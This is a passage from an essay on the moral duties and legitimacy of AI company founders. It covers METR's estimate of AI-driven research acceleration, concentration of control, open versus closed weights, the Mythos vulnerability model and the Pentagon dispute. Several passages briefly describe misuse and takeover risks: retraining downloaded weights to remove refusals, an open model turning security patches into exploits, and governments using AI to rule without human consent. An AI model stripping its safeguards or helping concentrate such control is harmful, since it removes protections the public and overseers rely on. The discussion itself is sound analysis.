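AI could also concentrate control by helping whoever is ahead stay ahead. At Anthropic's invitation, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying the acceleration of the company's AI research and development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

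The main estimate, based on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

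Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, tried to work out what the doubling implies. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons, progress comes from bigger computers and better methods. If overall progress doubled while computers grew at their old pace, methods must have improved two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, then

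rate of discovery = √(work × experiments),

so with experiments growing as before, work has to increase by the square of two to three, which is four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because the easy discoveries go first. Anthropic's staff told METR that they were about twelve times as productive with the company's best internal model. The numbers agree nicely, but METR considered those informal polls very weak evidence, and Cotra calls her own estimate very uncertain. She adds that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

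Faster research doesn't necessarily lengthen a lead, though. Suppose a company is four steps ahead of its nearest rival and each advances one step a month, so the rival is four months behind. If both double their pace, the rival is only two months behind. If only the leader doubles its pace, after a year it is 16 steps ahead and the rival is 16 months behind.

METR's study doesn't show which of these is happening. According to Bot Mutiny, the acceleration was 1.4 times when the study included models from every developer. That could mean Anthropic is widening its lead, but METR offered other explanations, including that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. No outside group has studied OpenAI or Google in the same way.

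The study weakens the evidence from public rankings. Anthropic hasn't released the models behind its acceleration, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains. Rankings of published models therefore can't show how far a company's private models are ahead of what everyone else can use.

### Reasons to doubt it

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they assume technological progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This is a real gap, because people who are losing their jobs can still vote, strike, sue and block data centre construction for quite a long time before they become powerless, and companies lose sales when their customers have no income. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that each step is small and profitable, so people may never find the moment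 to resist, as has more or less happened with online privacy.

AI also depends on many people who don't work for AI companies. A founder who wanted to rule a country would need chips from Taiwan, electricity from a grid that others run, and technicians to replace whatever broke. Governments have the courts and the police, and can cut off the power. These are good reasons to doubt that a company could seize control soon. But a government that used AI to rule without its soldiers' consent would already have most of these things.

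It is also unclear whether AI can replace AI researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's view that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's staff mostly use it as an assistant, so they could still halt the company's work by leaving. METR saw no serious bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident.

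The AI Now Institute's 2025 report agrees that a few firms have too much power, but calls that power "vastly inflated" and doubts that the business can pay for itself. It noted that investors then valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. The company was worth about 18 times that at its offering price in November 2026. A high share price can't prove that the profits will arrive, but these companies have lasted longer than people predicting their collapse expected.

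The dangerous kinds of concentration are therefore possible but not established. A founder has duties now despite this uncertainty, because if she waits until staff, customers and rivals can no longer check her power, nobody will be able to make her act.

### What concentration does to each duty

When several people could help, each can leave some of the work to the others. Concentrated control removes that option, most clearly when one company holds the information. Outsiders can't find out how quickly Anthropic's unreleased models are improving unless the company gives them access, as it did with METR. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR also thought the public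 version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that the causes are commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is respectable if a faster race is dangerous, though it is hard to separate from the first. It doesn't justify withholding the evidence from people who aren't racing. The founders could show all of it to a second evaluator or a government agency, which could then say publicly whether METR's conclusions follow.

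Concentration affects the duties about risk in a less obvious way, because having fewer developers may make everyone safer. Suppose each developer independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

or about 18% with twenty developers and 5% with five. But each of the five is responsible for a larger part of the total than each of the twenty, and can't hide in a crowd. Each also serves more people. If a third of the world's hospitals use one model, a fault in it could harm patients in all of them on the same morning, and they couldn't send the patients to a hospital that uses something else as easily as they could in a varied market. A founder with that many dependents has to test more carefully than one with a few thousand customers.

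A founder owes the public more if she received something that hardly anyone else could use. As training gets more expensive, fewer companies can turn other people's writing into a product, and a company with few rivals can keep more of the gain instead of passing it on through lower prices. The companies that rent out the chips also take part of the gain, so they should pay part of whatever the industry owes. Concentration doesn't increase what founders owe for roads and courts, because everyone can still use them.

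Concentrated control does the most damage to promises, because it makes them harder to enforce. Dana has no competitors, so if she breaks her word, the poor clinics can complain but can't go elsewhere. Employees who joined an AI company because of its promises have a similar problem, since there are only a few other places to do the same work, and Jacob Coxon had already tried two of them. If AI takes over much of the research, threatening to resign will give employees even less leverage. A founder who meant her promise should therefore give someone who doesn't depend on her the power to enforce it, and do so early, while her staff can still insist on it.

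### Five signatures or twenty

Few developers also means fewer people to persuade. Suppose a safety measure works only if every developer adopts it, and each independently agrees with probability 0.9. All five agree with probability

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

and all twenty with probability

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

One founder's decision also makes more difference in the smaller group. If she is certain to agree, the chance that all five agree rises from 59% to 66%. In the group of twenty, the chance that all agree rises only from 12% to less than 14%.

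The smaller group has this advantage only because everyone has to agree. If four in five were enough, the five developers would succeed 92% of the time and the twenty about 96%. Small numbers help most when a single holdout can spoil the result. Founders who cite the race say this is true of AI, so they can't also say that agreement is hopeless because there are too many competitors.

The developers' decisions also depend on one another. Each may agree to slow down only if the others do. If so, a founder who goes first and says what she would accept from the rest can change several decisions at once. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Dario Amodei's call to slow down. With Anthropic, that makes four of the five developers in the table. Mark Zuckerberg was unconvinced, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the developers their chips,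 disagreed. But expressing support is easy, and none of the four has yet had to obey a common limit.

An agreement among the five wouldn't cover everyone either. If Chinese developers are about seven months behind and keep working, the American companies could pause together for roughly that long before someone else took the lead. The pause might last longer, because developers who learn from the leaders' models would have less to copy.

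Founders who can easily agree to be careful can just as easily agree to raise prices or keep newcomers out. American competition law restricts agreements among rivals for this reason, so founders who want a joint slowdown probably need the government's approval. Even if they don't need it, they should involve officials and outside experts and publish the terms, so that others can check that the limits concern safety. Under those conditions, concentration strengthens a founder's duty to seek restraint, because she has fewer people to convince and can reach them more easily.

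### Open models or guarded ones

In July 2026, the industry divided over how to remedy concentration. The Chinese company Moonshot had announced Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, and some American officials wanted to restrict access to Chinese models. On 24 July, a group led by Nvidia and Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter asking policymakers not to limit open-weight models prematurely. By 2 August it had 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026), including OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX. Anthropic was the only major American developer that didn't sign.

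The signatories argue that open models let people choose a supplier, keep control of their own data and avoid depending on a few companies. They also think closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

Around the same time, Altman said it would be "very, very bad" if a single company or government controlled AI, and described the choice as "AI authoritarianism or liberty", according to News Anyway. TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* interprets his remarks about people who would trade liberty for safety as aimed at Amodei. But OpenAI and Anthropic differ less in practice than in rhetoric. Both keep their leading models closed, although OpenAI has released two open-weight models and Anthropic has released none.

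Anthropic holds that more capable models need stronger safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. The letter's signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers'.

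Recent evidence supports both sides of that exchange. A fix for a security flaw in the Firefox browser can become public before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. An attacker can do this at home, and no company can cut off his access. But Mozilla, which makes Firefox, signed the letter, presumably because its programmers want strong models they can inspect and run.

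The companies in this dispute all have a commercial interest in the positions they take. Fortune (2026) asked whether the American companies' enthusiasm for open models was genuine. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computers, so free models bring them customers. Anthropic sells access to closed models. These interests help to explain which kind of concentration each company worries about, but they don't make either argument wrong.

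Open weights make models more widely available but do little to reduce the concentration of chips, money or voting control. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary office computer, so most users will rent machines to run it. An open model would still be a great improvement for Beth's hospitals, because another firm could offer them the same service and they could hire their own experts to examine it, but it would give them no say over what the leading companies build next.

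The two dangers in this section also call for opposite decisions about publishing a model's weights. Publishing them directly addresses the danger that one group will have powerful AI while everyone else has none. But it makes it harder to prevent a powerful model from helping someone make a weapon, because five developers might agree on a limit and thousands of people with the weights won't. A founder has to judge which danger a particular model adds to more. A model that writes good letters in forty languages should probably be open, but one that can break into a power station probably shouldn't be, at least until the station's operators have had time to repair its defences.

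Publishing a model also can't be undone, so a founder who is unsure has a reason to wait. The drawback is that she alone has the model while she waits. If she gives safety as her reason, she should let outsiders test that reason, give defenders access in the meantime, and say what would have to change before she released the model.

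## Whether private power over the public can be legitimate

Most of the duties discussed so far are duties to use power well. Legitimacy is the moral right to exercise power over others, and someone can lack that right while using the power very well. For example, a founder who holds back a dangerous model, lets outsiders test her reasons and gives defenders early access may be using her power as well as anyone could. Many people would still question her legitimacy, because they think the decision was never hers to make.

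### The kindly master

Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, revived an old form of this objection in *Republicanism* (1997). He considers a slave whose kind master never beats him and seldom gives him orders. Pettit thinks the slave isn't free at all, because the master could start interfering at any time, for any reason or none, and nobody could stop him. If freedom were only the absence of interference, the slave would be almost as free as his master. Pettit says a person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used badly.

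The slave has to watch the master's moods and avoid annoying him. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit proposes testing whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. An administrator at one of Beth's hospitals would probably fail this test. Beth has always treated him fairly, but her emergency-room program has no rivals left, so he would think hard before testifying against her at a public hearing.

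Pettit doesn't object to all interference. A law against drunk driving interferes with drivers, but it doesn't dominate them if they share control over the people who make it. So the hospitals need some control over what Beth can do to them, not just a nicer founder.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the older view of freedom, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If the master will almost certainly never use his whip, they say, the whip takes away little of the slave's freedom. This is a fair criticism of Pettit's claim that the slave has no freedom. But their argument is less reassuring about founders, because nobody can reliably predict how Beth will behave in ten years, or how the person who gets her shares will. Whatever the odds, the hospitals can also complain that she answers to nobody when she changes her mind.

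### Correct, but not the boss

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls it a fallacy to infer from someone's expertise that she has the right to give orders. Even if a newspaper investigates a murder more thoroughly than any jury and reaches the right answer when the jury doesn't, it still can't jail anyone.

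Estlund defends democracy partly because he expects it to decide better than chance. But he also requires that a justification for power be acceptable to every reasonable point of view among the people subject to it, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. An AI founder who claims to know best what humanity needs would have to persuade people who doubt that she is an expert on that.

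With Pettit's and Estlund's ideas, the case against founders' power runs like this:

1. Some decisions about AI govern people, because they set terms that those people must live with and can't easily avoid.
2. Nobody may govern people without authorisation from them and a way for them to contest the decisions.
3. Founders who make such decisions have no authorisation, and most of the people affected can't contest them.
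4. Deciding well doesn't supply either.
5. So a founder's first duty is to submit this power to people whom the public has authorised and can contest. Using it well comes second.

Friedman's complaint about unelected executives is similar but narrower, since he was mainly worried about how they spend money. This argument also applies to a founder who spends nothing on social causes but decides what a dangerous system will do.

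### When a company governs

Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government* (2017) gives the best reason to think a business can govern. She holds that a government exists wherever some people can give orders to others and punish them for disobeying. It is private when the people under it have no say in how it runs and no standing to demand that it consider their interests. She argues that most American workplaces are private governments. An employer can often fire workers for what they posted online over the weekend, and they have nobody to appeal to.

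The economist Tyler Cowen replies in the same book that employers compete for staff, so a worker who dislikes one boss can look for another. Anderson thinks this is like denying that Mussolini was a dictator because Italians could emigrate.

She is correct that a right to leave doesn't make the orders legitimate, but how hard it is to leave matters a great deal. Hospitals can replace Ana's program within a month, so her rules are closer to an offer than an order. Most businesses that use Claude can also switch, so premise 1 is false for most customers.

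Being able to leave helps only customers, though. If someone uses a stolen model to shut down a city's power station, the residents can't protect themselves by cancelling a subscription. The argument is strongest for decisions about what to build and how to guard it, and for cases like Beth's, where the customers can't leave.

Defenders of founders can also say that the state still makes the law. Congress could ban a model next month, so founders, like bakers, decide only what legislators have left to them. This reply is strong when a legislature has considered a question and chosen not to act. It is weaker when legislators don't know what a company has built, or when the company pays to keep them from acting. People also remain subject to a founder's power until legislators act, just as a kindly master's slave remains unfree until the legislature abolishes slavery.

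The philosopher Seth Lazar calls systems that exercise power over people "automatic authorities". He asks separately what the power is for, how its holders use it, and who they are. Good aims address only the first question. According to the legal scholar Gilad Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), Lazar thinks such systems shape what people may know, what they may have and what their options will be. The people who design them therefore owe the public enough explanation for a reasonable person to judge whether the power over her is legitimate.

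Companies find it easier to improve how they use power than to justify who has it. Meta set up an Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts and gives reasons for its decisions. Abiri thinks such bodies can reduce arbitrariness and help justify how a company moderates speech. But they can't justify that company, or its chief executive, having so much power over public debate. Similarly, an appeals board at Beth's company could correct a mistake about one patient, but Beth would still write the rules the board applies.

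### A pope on power held by a few

In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter on Church teaching, Pope Leo XIV says that AI developers have a particular responsibility, and he objects to a few people holding power over the technology. He signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum* (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026).

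The anniversary matters because *Rerum Novarum* was about industrialists and their workers. Leo XIII wrote that a small number of very rich men had laid on the labouring poor a yoke "little better than that of slavery itself". He also defended private property and workers' right to form associations. He therefore accepted that a man could own a factory but denied that owning it entitled him to rule the people in it.

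*Magnifica Humanitas* claims that developers have a particular responsibility, and it also objects to power being held by a few. If developers had only the responsibility, they could meet it by being very careful masters, and a founder might even cite it as a reason to keep control. The second claim rules out that argument. It needn't rest on religion, since Pettit reaches much the same conclusion from Roman ideas about slavery.

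### Who could use Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Instead of releasing the model to the public, it gave access to a group of partners, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, so that they could repair the flaws first.

Julie Guirado, who runs the Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objects in Persuasion (2026) that Anthropic decided all this alone. By her account, no outside agency approved building the model, no independent body evaluated it, and no regulator heard about it in advance. She adds that news came out a few weeks later that unauthorised users had accessed Mythos anyway.

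Anthropic's decision about who could use the model to look for security flaws did govern people. Anyone who used a vulnerable computer depended on that decision and had no say in it. But it is hard to see what else Anthropic should have done that week. Releasing the model to everyone would have helped attackers as well as defenders, and debating each flaw in public would have shown attackers where to look.

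Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), offers the most serious defence of letting the expert decide. On his "service conception", authority exists to help the people subject to it. A person has legitimate authority over others if they would do better at what they already have reason to do by following her directives than by working it out themselves. Suppose that doctors ranking emergency patients make 8 serious mistakes in every 100 cases when unaided, and 5 when they follow Beth's program. On Raz's view, a doctor has a good reason to follow the program even when her hunch differs.

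A company that makes web browsers likewise does better by repairing the flaws Mythos finds than by guessing where they are. So Raz's account supports Anthropic's authority over some technical questions. But it covers only questions where following the expert helps. Anthropic's engineers may know best which flaw is most dangerous, but that doesn't make them experts on whether a Brazilian water company should get help before an American bank. Raz also held that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly, and how a society shares out protection is plausibly one of them.

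Estlund's own book contains a better defence of what Anthropic did. He imagines a flight attendant who takes charge after a crash and tells an uninjured passenger to help the wounded. The passenger never agreed to obey her, but Estlund thinks she has authority over him because it would be wrong of him to refuse. Somebody has to coordinate the rescue, and she is there and knows the aircraft.

Anthropic was in a similar position to the flight attendant when it found the flaws. But the example also limits the authority Anthropic could claim, because the flight attendant's authority ends when the ambulances arrive, and she can't use it to decide who gets compensation. A founder who claims authority because of an emergency should therefore say when the emergency will end. In the Mythos case, Anthropic could have published the rules for choosing partners without disclosing any flaws, let anyone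 left out apply, and asked public cybersecurity agencies in several countries to take over the choosing as soon as they could.

How the emergency arose also matters, because Anthropic built the model, while the flight attendant didn't crash the plane. According to Guirado's essay in Persuasion, Anthropic didn't set out to give Mythos this ability, which appeared as developers worked on reasoning and coding. But a company that expects to keep building more capable models can expect more such surprises, and after the first few it can no longer claim that it had no time to consult anyone.

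### The Pentagon's demand

No elected official had demanded anything in the Mythos case, but in the dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic, a private company, refused an elected government's demand.

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified networks. It allowed nearly every military use but refused mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". When Anthropic wouldn't agree, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that they would cut the company out of the government's supply chain. Hegseth's formal order on 3 March led to a ban on Anthropic's products in the department's systems and in contractors' work for the department, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) recounts.

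Dario Amodei gave his reasons within hours of the announcement, in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He thought current models were nowhere near reliable enough to fire weapons without a person involved, and that nobody had worked out who would oversee an army of drones with no human soldiers. On surveillance, he said the government could buy data that private firms had collected and have AI analyse all of it. He said this wasn't illegal, but had never been useful before AI.

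The courts have since disagreed. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, blocked one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, under a different law, by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that one government win is enough to cause trouble for contractors. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed this on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to hear it.

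The argument from legitimacy seems at first to favour the Pentagon, because voters chose the president and can replace his party, but they can't replace Amodei. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, welcomed the September ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The appeals judges had a related practical worry that Anthropic could train its restrictions into the model itself, so a defence system that relied on Claude might fail to act when a commander expected it to.

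A company would hold a serious kind of private power if it hid a restriction in its product or could add one after delivery. A supplier that can secretly disable an army's equipment has a veto over how an elected government uses that equipment. But Anthropic stated its two limits openly. The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude once it was in use, though the judges still thought Anthropic could influence it through training and updates.

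A company that refuses to sell on a buyer's terms isn't governing the buyer, provided that the buyer can go elsewhere. The Pentagon could. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Judge Lin, who ruled against the Pentagon, wrote that it was "free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticises Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by keeping control over lawful military uses, but he agrees that a company may decline the government's business. Both sides therefore accept that Anthropic may refuse, but they disagree about whether the government could then treat the refusal as a security threat.

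If all five leading developers refused, the Pentagon would find it much harder to get the work done elsewhere, and their refusals together would look more like a law. The founders would then owe it to the public to put their case to Congress and accept its answer about what the government may do, even if some of them still wouldn't do the work themselves.

An election doesn't authorise everything an official wants, either. Estlund's question also applies to a defence secretary, who has to answer it by pointing to a law that gives him the power. Amodei says the law didn't address mass analysis of purchased data because nobody had foreseen it. If so, neither he nor Hegseth could point to a decision by the people's representatives in favour of it. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to supply things for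 national defence. Anthropic could have challenged that in court too, but Hegseth would at least have been claiming authority under an act of Congress. Lin found that the designation was meant to make an example of a critic.

A warning from seventeen former national security officials is good evidence for the view that governments would abuse AI worse than companies do. They told the appeals court that its ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A government also has an army and prisons, and if AI let it use force without soldiers' consent, it could dominate people far more thoroughly than a company that sells them software.

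The objection defeats the conclusion if it means that founders should hand their systems to whoever currently runs the government, but it doesn't show that founders should keep the power. A prisoner who fears a violent guard has no reason to want the prison's owner to run the prison unsupervised. Premise 2 requires power to be both authorised and open to challenge, so a founder should neither keep unchecked power nor give it to an official. Courts, legislatures and other countries' governments could each hold some of the power.

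### Which humans?

By November the argument had moved from who should control AI to whether people should control it at all. On 16 November Sam Altman mocked the idea of curing cancer in exchange for living like a labrador, spoiled by machines but with no control over the future, according to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

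Three days later Axios, citing several unnamed sources, reported that people inside Anthropic commonly believe humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. It also mentioned a company slide from several years earlier that described a vision of a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The newsletter Obsolete attributes the words to Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders who control the company's votes.

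Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of Axios's follow-up, reports that he distinguished handing over government, which he opposes, from letting AI do particular jobs such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. He compared government by AI to autocracy, according to Perfil's *Es absurdo”: el CEO de Anthropic negó querer ceder el control humano*.

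His critics could quote older remarks. In February he had told *The New York Times* that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Late in 2024 he had predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders", giving orders to people and other systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* points out that his reply didn't address these remarks. The February remark is consistent with his distinction, since letting a machine perform an operation is different from letting it run a country. The 2024 remark was a prediction, which doesn't mean he wanted it to come true, but he would have done better to say so.

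The distinction is not clear-cut. Beth's program only decides which patient a doctor sees first, but because it does this in thousands of hospitals, it governs who waits. A self-driving car serves a passenger who chose to ride in it, but it may have to follow somebody's rule about how much danger to impose on pedestrians. Whether the job is narrow matters less than whether the people affected can refuse it and whether whoever set the rule answers to them.

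More importantly, Altman and Wang don't specify which humans should have control. "Human control" would include one man controlling every AI system, just as it would include the power of Pettit's kindly master. Wang's own employer has a controlling shareholder whom all the others together can't outvote, and Altman himself has warned against one company having a controlling AI. An executive who is serious about other people's agency has to say how they could overrule him.

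In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei told CBS that one government could abuse AI as easily as one company could, but that he was open to "some kind of joint governance" by a combination of democracies. He wasn't sure about "handing over" the company, and thought the arrangement would be "the work of years". The same month, he told CNN that he was uneasy about private companies having so much control and that the technology "belongs to all of us", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*.

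Joint governance fits the argument well. Several democracies could watch each other, so no single president could use the AI systems against his opponents. But governments might disagree until it was too late to act, and people in countries outside the group would still have no say.

The newsletter Obsolete objects that an arrangement that takes years may come after the decisions that matter most, since Amodei has written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. In February he told a podcast that representative governments might have input into the principles that guide Claude, but added, "I wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow." Obsolete argues that a democratic process would begin with whether to build such a technology at all, and that Amodei has already made that choice for everyone else.

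Slowness is a drawback, particularly in an emergency. But a founder who says that legislatures are too slow for AI is partly causing the problem, because she helps set the pace of AI development. If she thinks joint governance is right, she has a reason to slow down until it can exist. She can also hand over decisions in stages, starting with those that affect the most people and are hardest to reverse.

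The newsletter's objection also goes too far in one respect, because requiring a referendum on every invention would give majorities too much power over what people may try. Nobody voted on the printing press or the personal computer. If AI is different, it is because its makers themselves say it could kill people who never used it. A founder who doesn't believe this can resist the demand for a vote more easily than Amodei can.

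### What a poll can't give

Most adults in the United States have little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, so founders there can't easily defend their power by saying the public trusts them. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, 59% held this view, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. More than half wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

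In spring 2025 Gallup asked about 3,000 American adults whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then develops more slowly, or to develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. 80% chose keeping the rules and 9% chose speed. The question mentioned slower development but not that medicines might arrive late as a result, and mentioning this could have lowered the 80%. Both polls came before the AI agents' break-ins of 2026, so opinion may have shifted since.

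These numbers are embarrassing for a founder who claims to speak for the public, but premise 3 would still hold if they were reversed and 90% of people trusted Anthropic. Approval is an opinion about how someone is using power. Authorisation is an act that gives someone power, which people can later take back. A popular surgeon still needs a patient's consent to operate, and a kind master's slaves might all like him without ever having authorised his power over them. If trust in Anthropic fell from 90% to 10%, the same founders would still be making the decisions. An unpopular government also keeps its authority at first, but it loses that authority if enough people vote against it at the next election.

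Abiri uses "legitimacy" differently, to mean that the people subject to power believe its holders exercise it rightfully. Polls can measure this belief, which matters because people cooperate more readily with power they consider rightful. He doesn't think popularity is enough to produce it, and proposes that recognised public bodies make the important rules, explain them in terms ordinary people understand, and let an impartial reviewer reconsider decisions. These steps would also help make power legitimate in the moral sense, as long as the reviewer can change the decisions.

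Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, convened about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles Anthropic trains Claude to follow. Obsolete dismisses this as market research, because the company decides whether and how to use the answers. That seems harsh about the motive, and it is better for a company to ask than not to, but the criticism is right that the panel had no authority. If Anthropic had promised beforehand to adopt what the panel chose, or to let an independent body rule on any departure from it, those 1,000 people would have had some power over Claude. Even then, their power would have been limited to the questions Anthropic asked, and the public they acted for would not have chosen them.

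## Which limits founders accept, and whether they hold

Founders who want to keep their power usually assure the public either that they are decent people or that they have already accepted limits on what they may do. The first assurance depends on how people behave once they have power, and the second on what founders do when keeping to a limit would mean giving up a lot.

### What power does to people

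Scandals can't show that power corrupts, because dishonest people may be keener to get it. Sturm and Antonakis (2015), in *Interpersonal Power*, find this flaw in much of the research on real organisations. Experimenters can avoid it by giving power to people at random. But many only ask participants to remember or imagine having power, and participants may guess the expected result.

In *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), DeCelles and colleagues used a memory exercise of this kind. They first measured the moral identity of 102 undergraduates, meaning how much being fair, caring and so on mattered to their sense of themselves. Some students then wrote about a time they had felt powerful, and others about an ordinary day. Next, each student could take up to ten points from a pool of 500 that they believed they were sharing. More points meant a better chance of winning $100, but if the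 group took too many, nobody could win.

According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, students who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who remembered being powerful, students with a weak moral identity took 7.5 and students with a strong one took about 5.5. A survey of 173 working adults found a similar pattern in who admitted to cheating their employer.

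This result favors founders, since it suggests that power makes conscientious people behave better. But nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly, and the method has a mixed record. In two of the three preregistered studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, common exercises of this type didn't make participants feel noticeably more powerful. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a database of replications, records that a large project failed to confirm a well-known finding that power makes people worse at seeing others' point of view. Lammers and colleagues defend the memory exercise, arguing that its effect depends on how easily people can recall having power, which could explain some of the failures.

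In the first experiment of *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues randomly chose 162 of 478 business students in Switzerland to be leaders. Leaders divided points worth cash between themselves and either one or three followers sitting in the same room. Every leader could choose a selfish option that gained the leader 5 points for every 6 the followers lost, and some also had a much more selfish option. Leaders with one follower and no extra option had a 39% chance of choosing selfishly. The chance was about 60% with either three followers or the extra option, and 78% with both.

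In the second experiment, the students first said what a responsible leader would do. Only about 3% picked the selfish option, and the researchers told everyone so. Then 168 of the students acted as leaders for 15 rounds, and some received more followers and later the extra option. Among leaders who had rejected selfishness beforehand, 47% of those whose power stayed small kept to their stated standard in all of the last ten rounds, compared with only 19% of those who gained power. Students who scored high for honesty on a personality test started out less selfish, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of more power.

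Antonakis co-wrote both this experiment and the 2015 review, so it isn't surprising that the experiment meets the review's standards. It still doesn't isolate power completely. The extra option offered a prize three times as large, so some leaders who resisted the smaller prize may have given in to the larger one. When a leader with three followers took 60 points, each follower lost only 20, which may also have been easier to excuse, as it was for Glover's bandits. Both conditions apply to founders, whose prizes are enormous and who can spread a harm thinly over a billion users.

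People also seem to value control for its own sake. Ernst Fehr and colleagues found in 2013 that people in charge often kept the right to decide even when handing it over would have earned them more money. FORRT's *The Lure of Authority* records a successful replication of that study.

The findings of larger reviews are less gloomy. Tyler Sabey's team combined more than 400 studies covering nearly 270,000 participants and found that people who feel powerful pay more attention to rewards and act more boldly, for good or ill. In W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), Sabey compares power to caffeine because he thinks it strengthens whatever tendencies a person already has.

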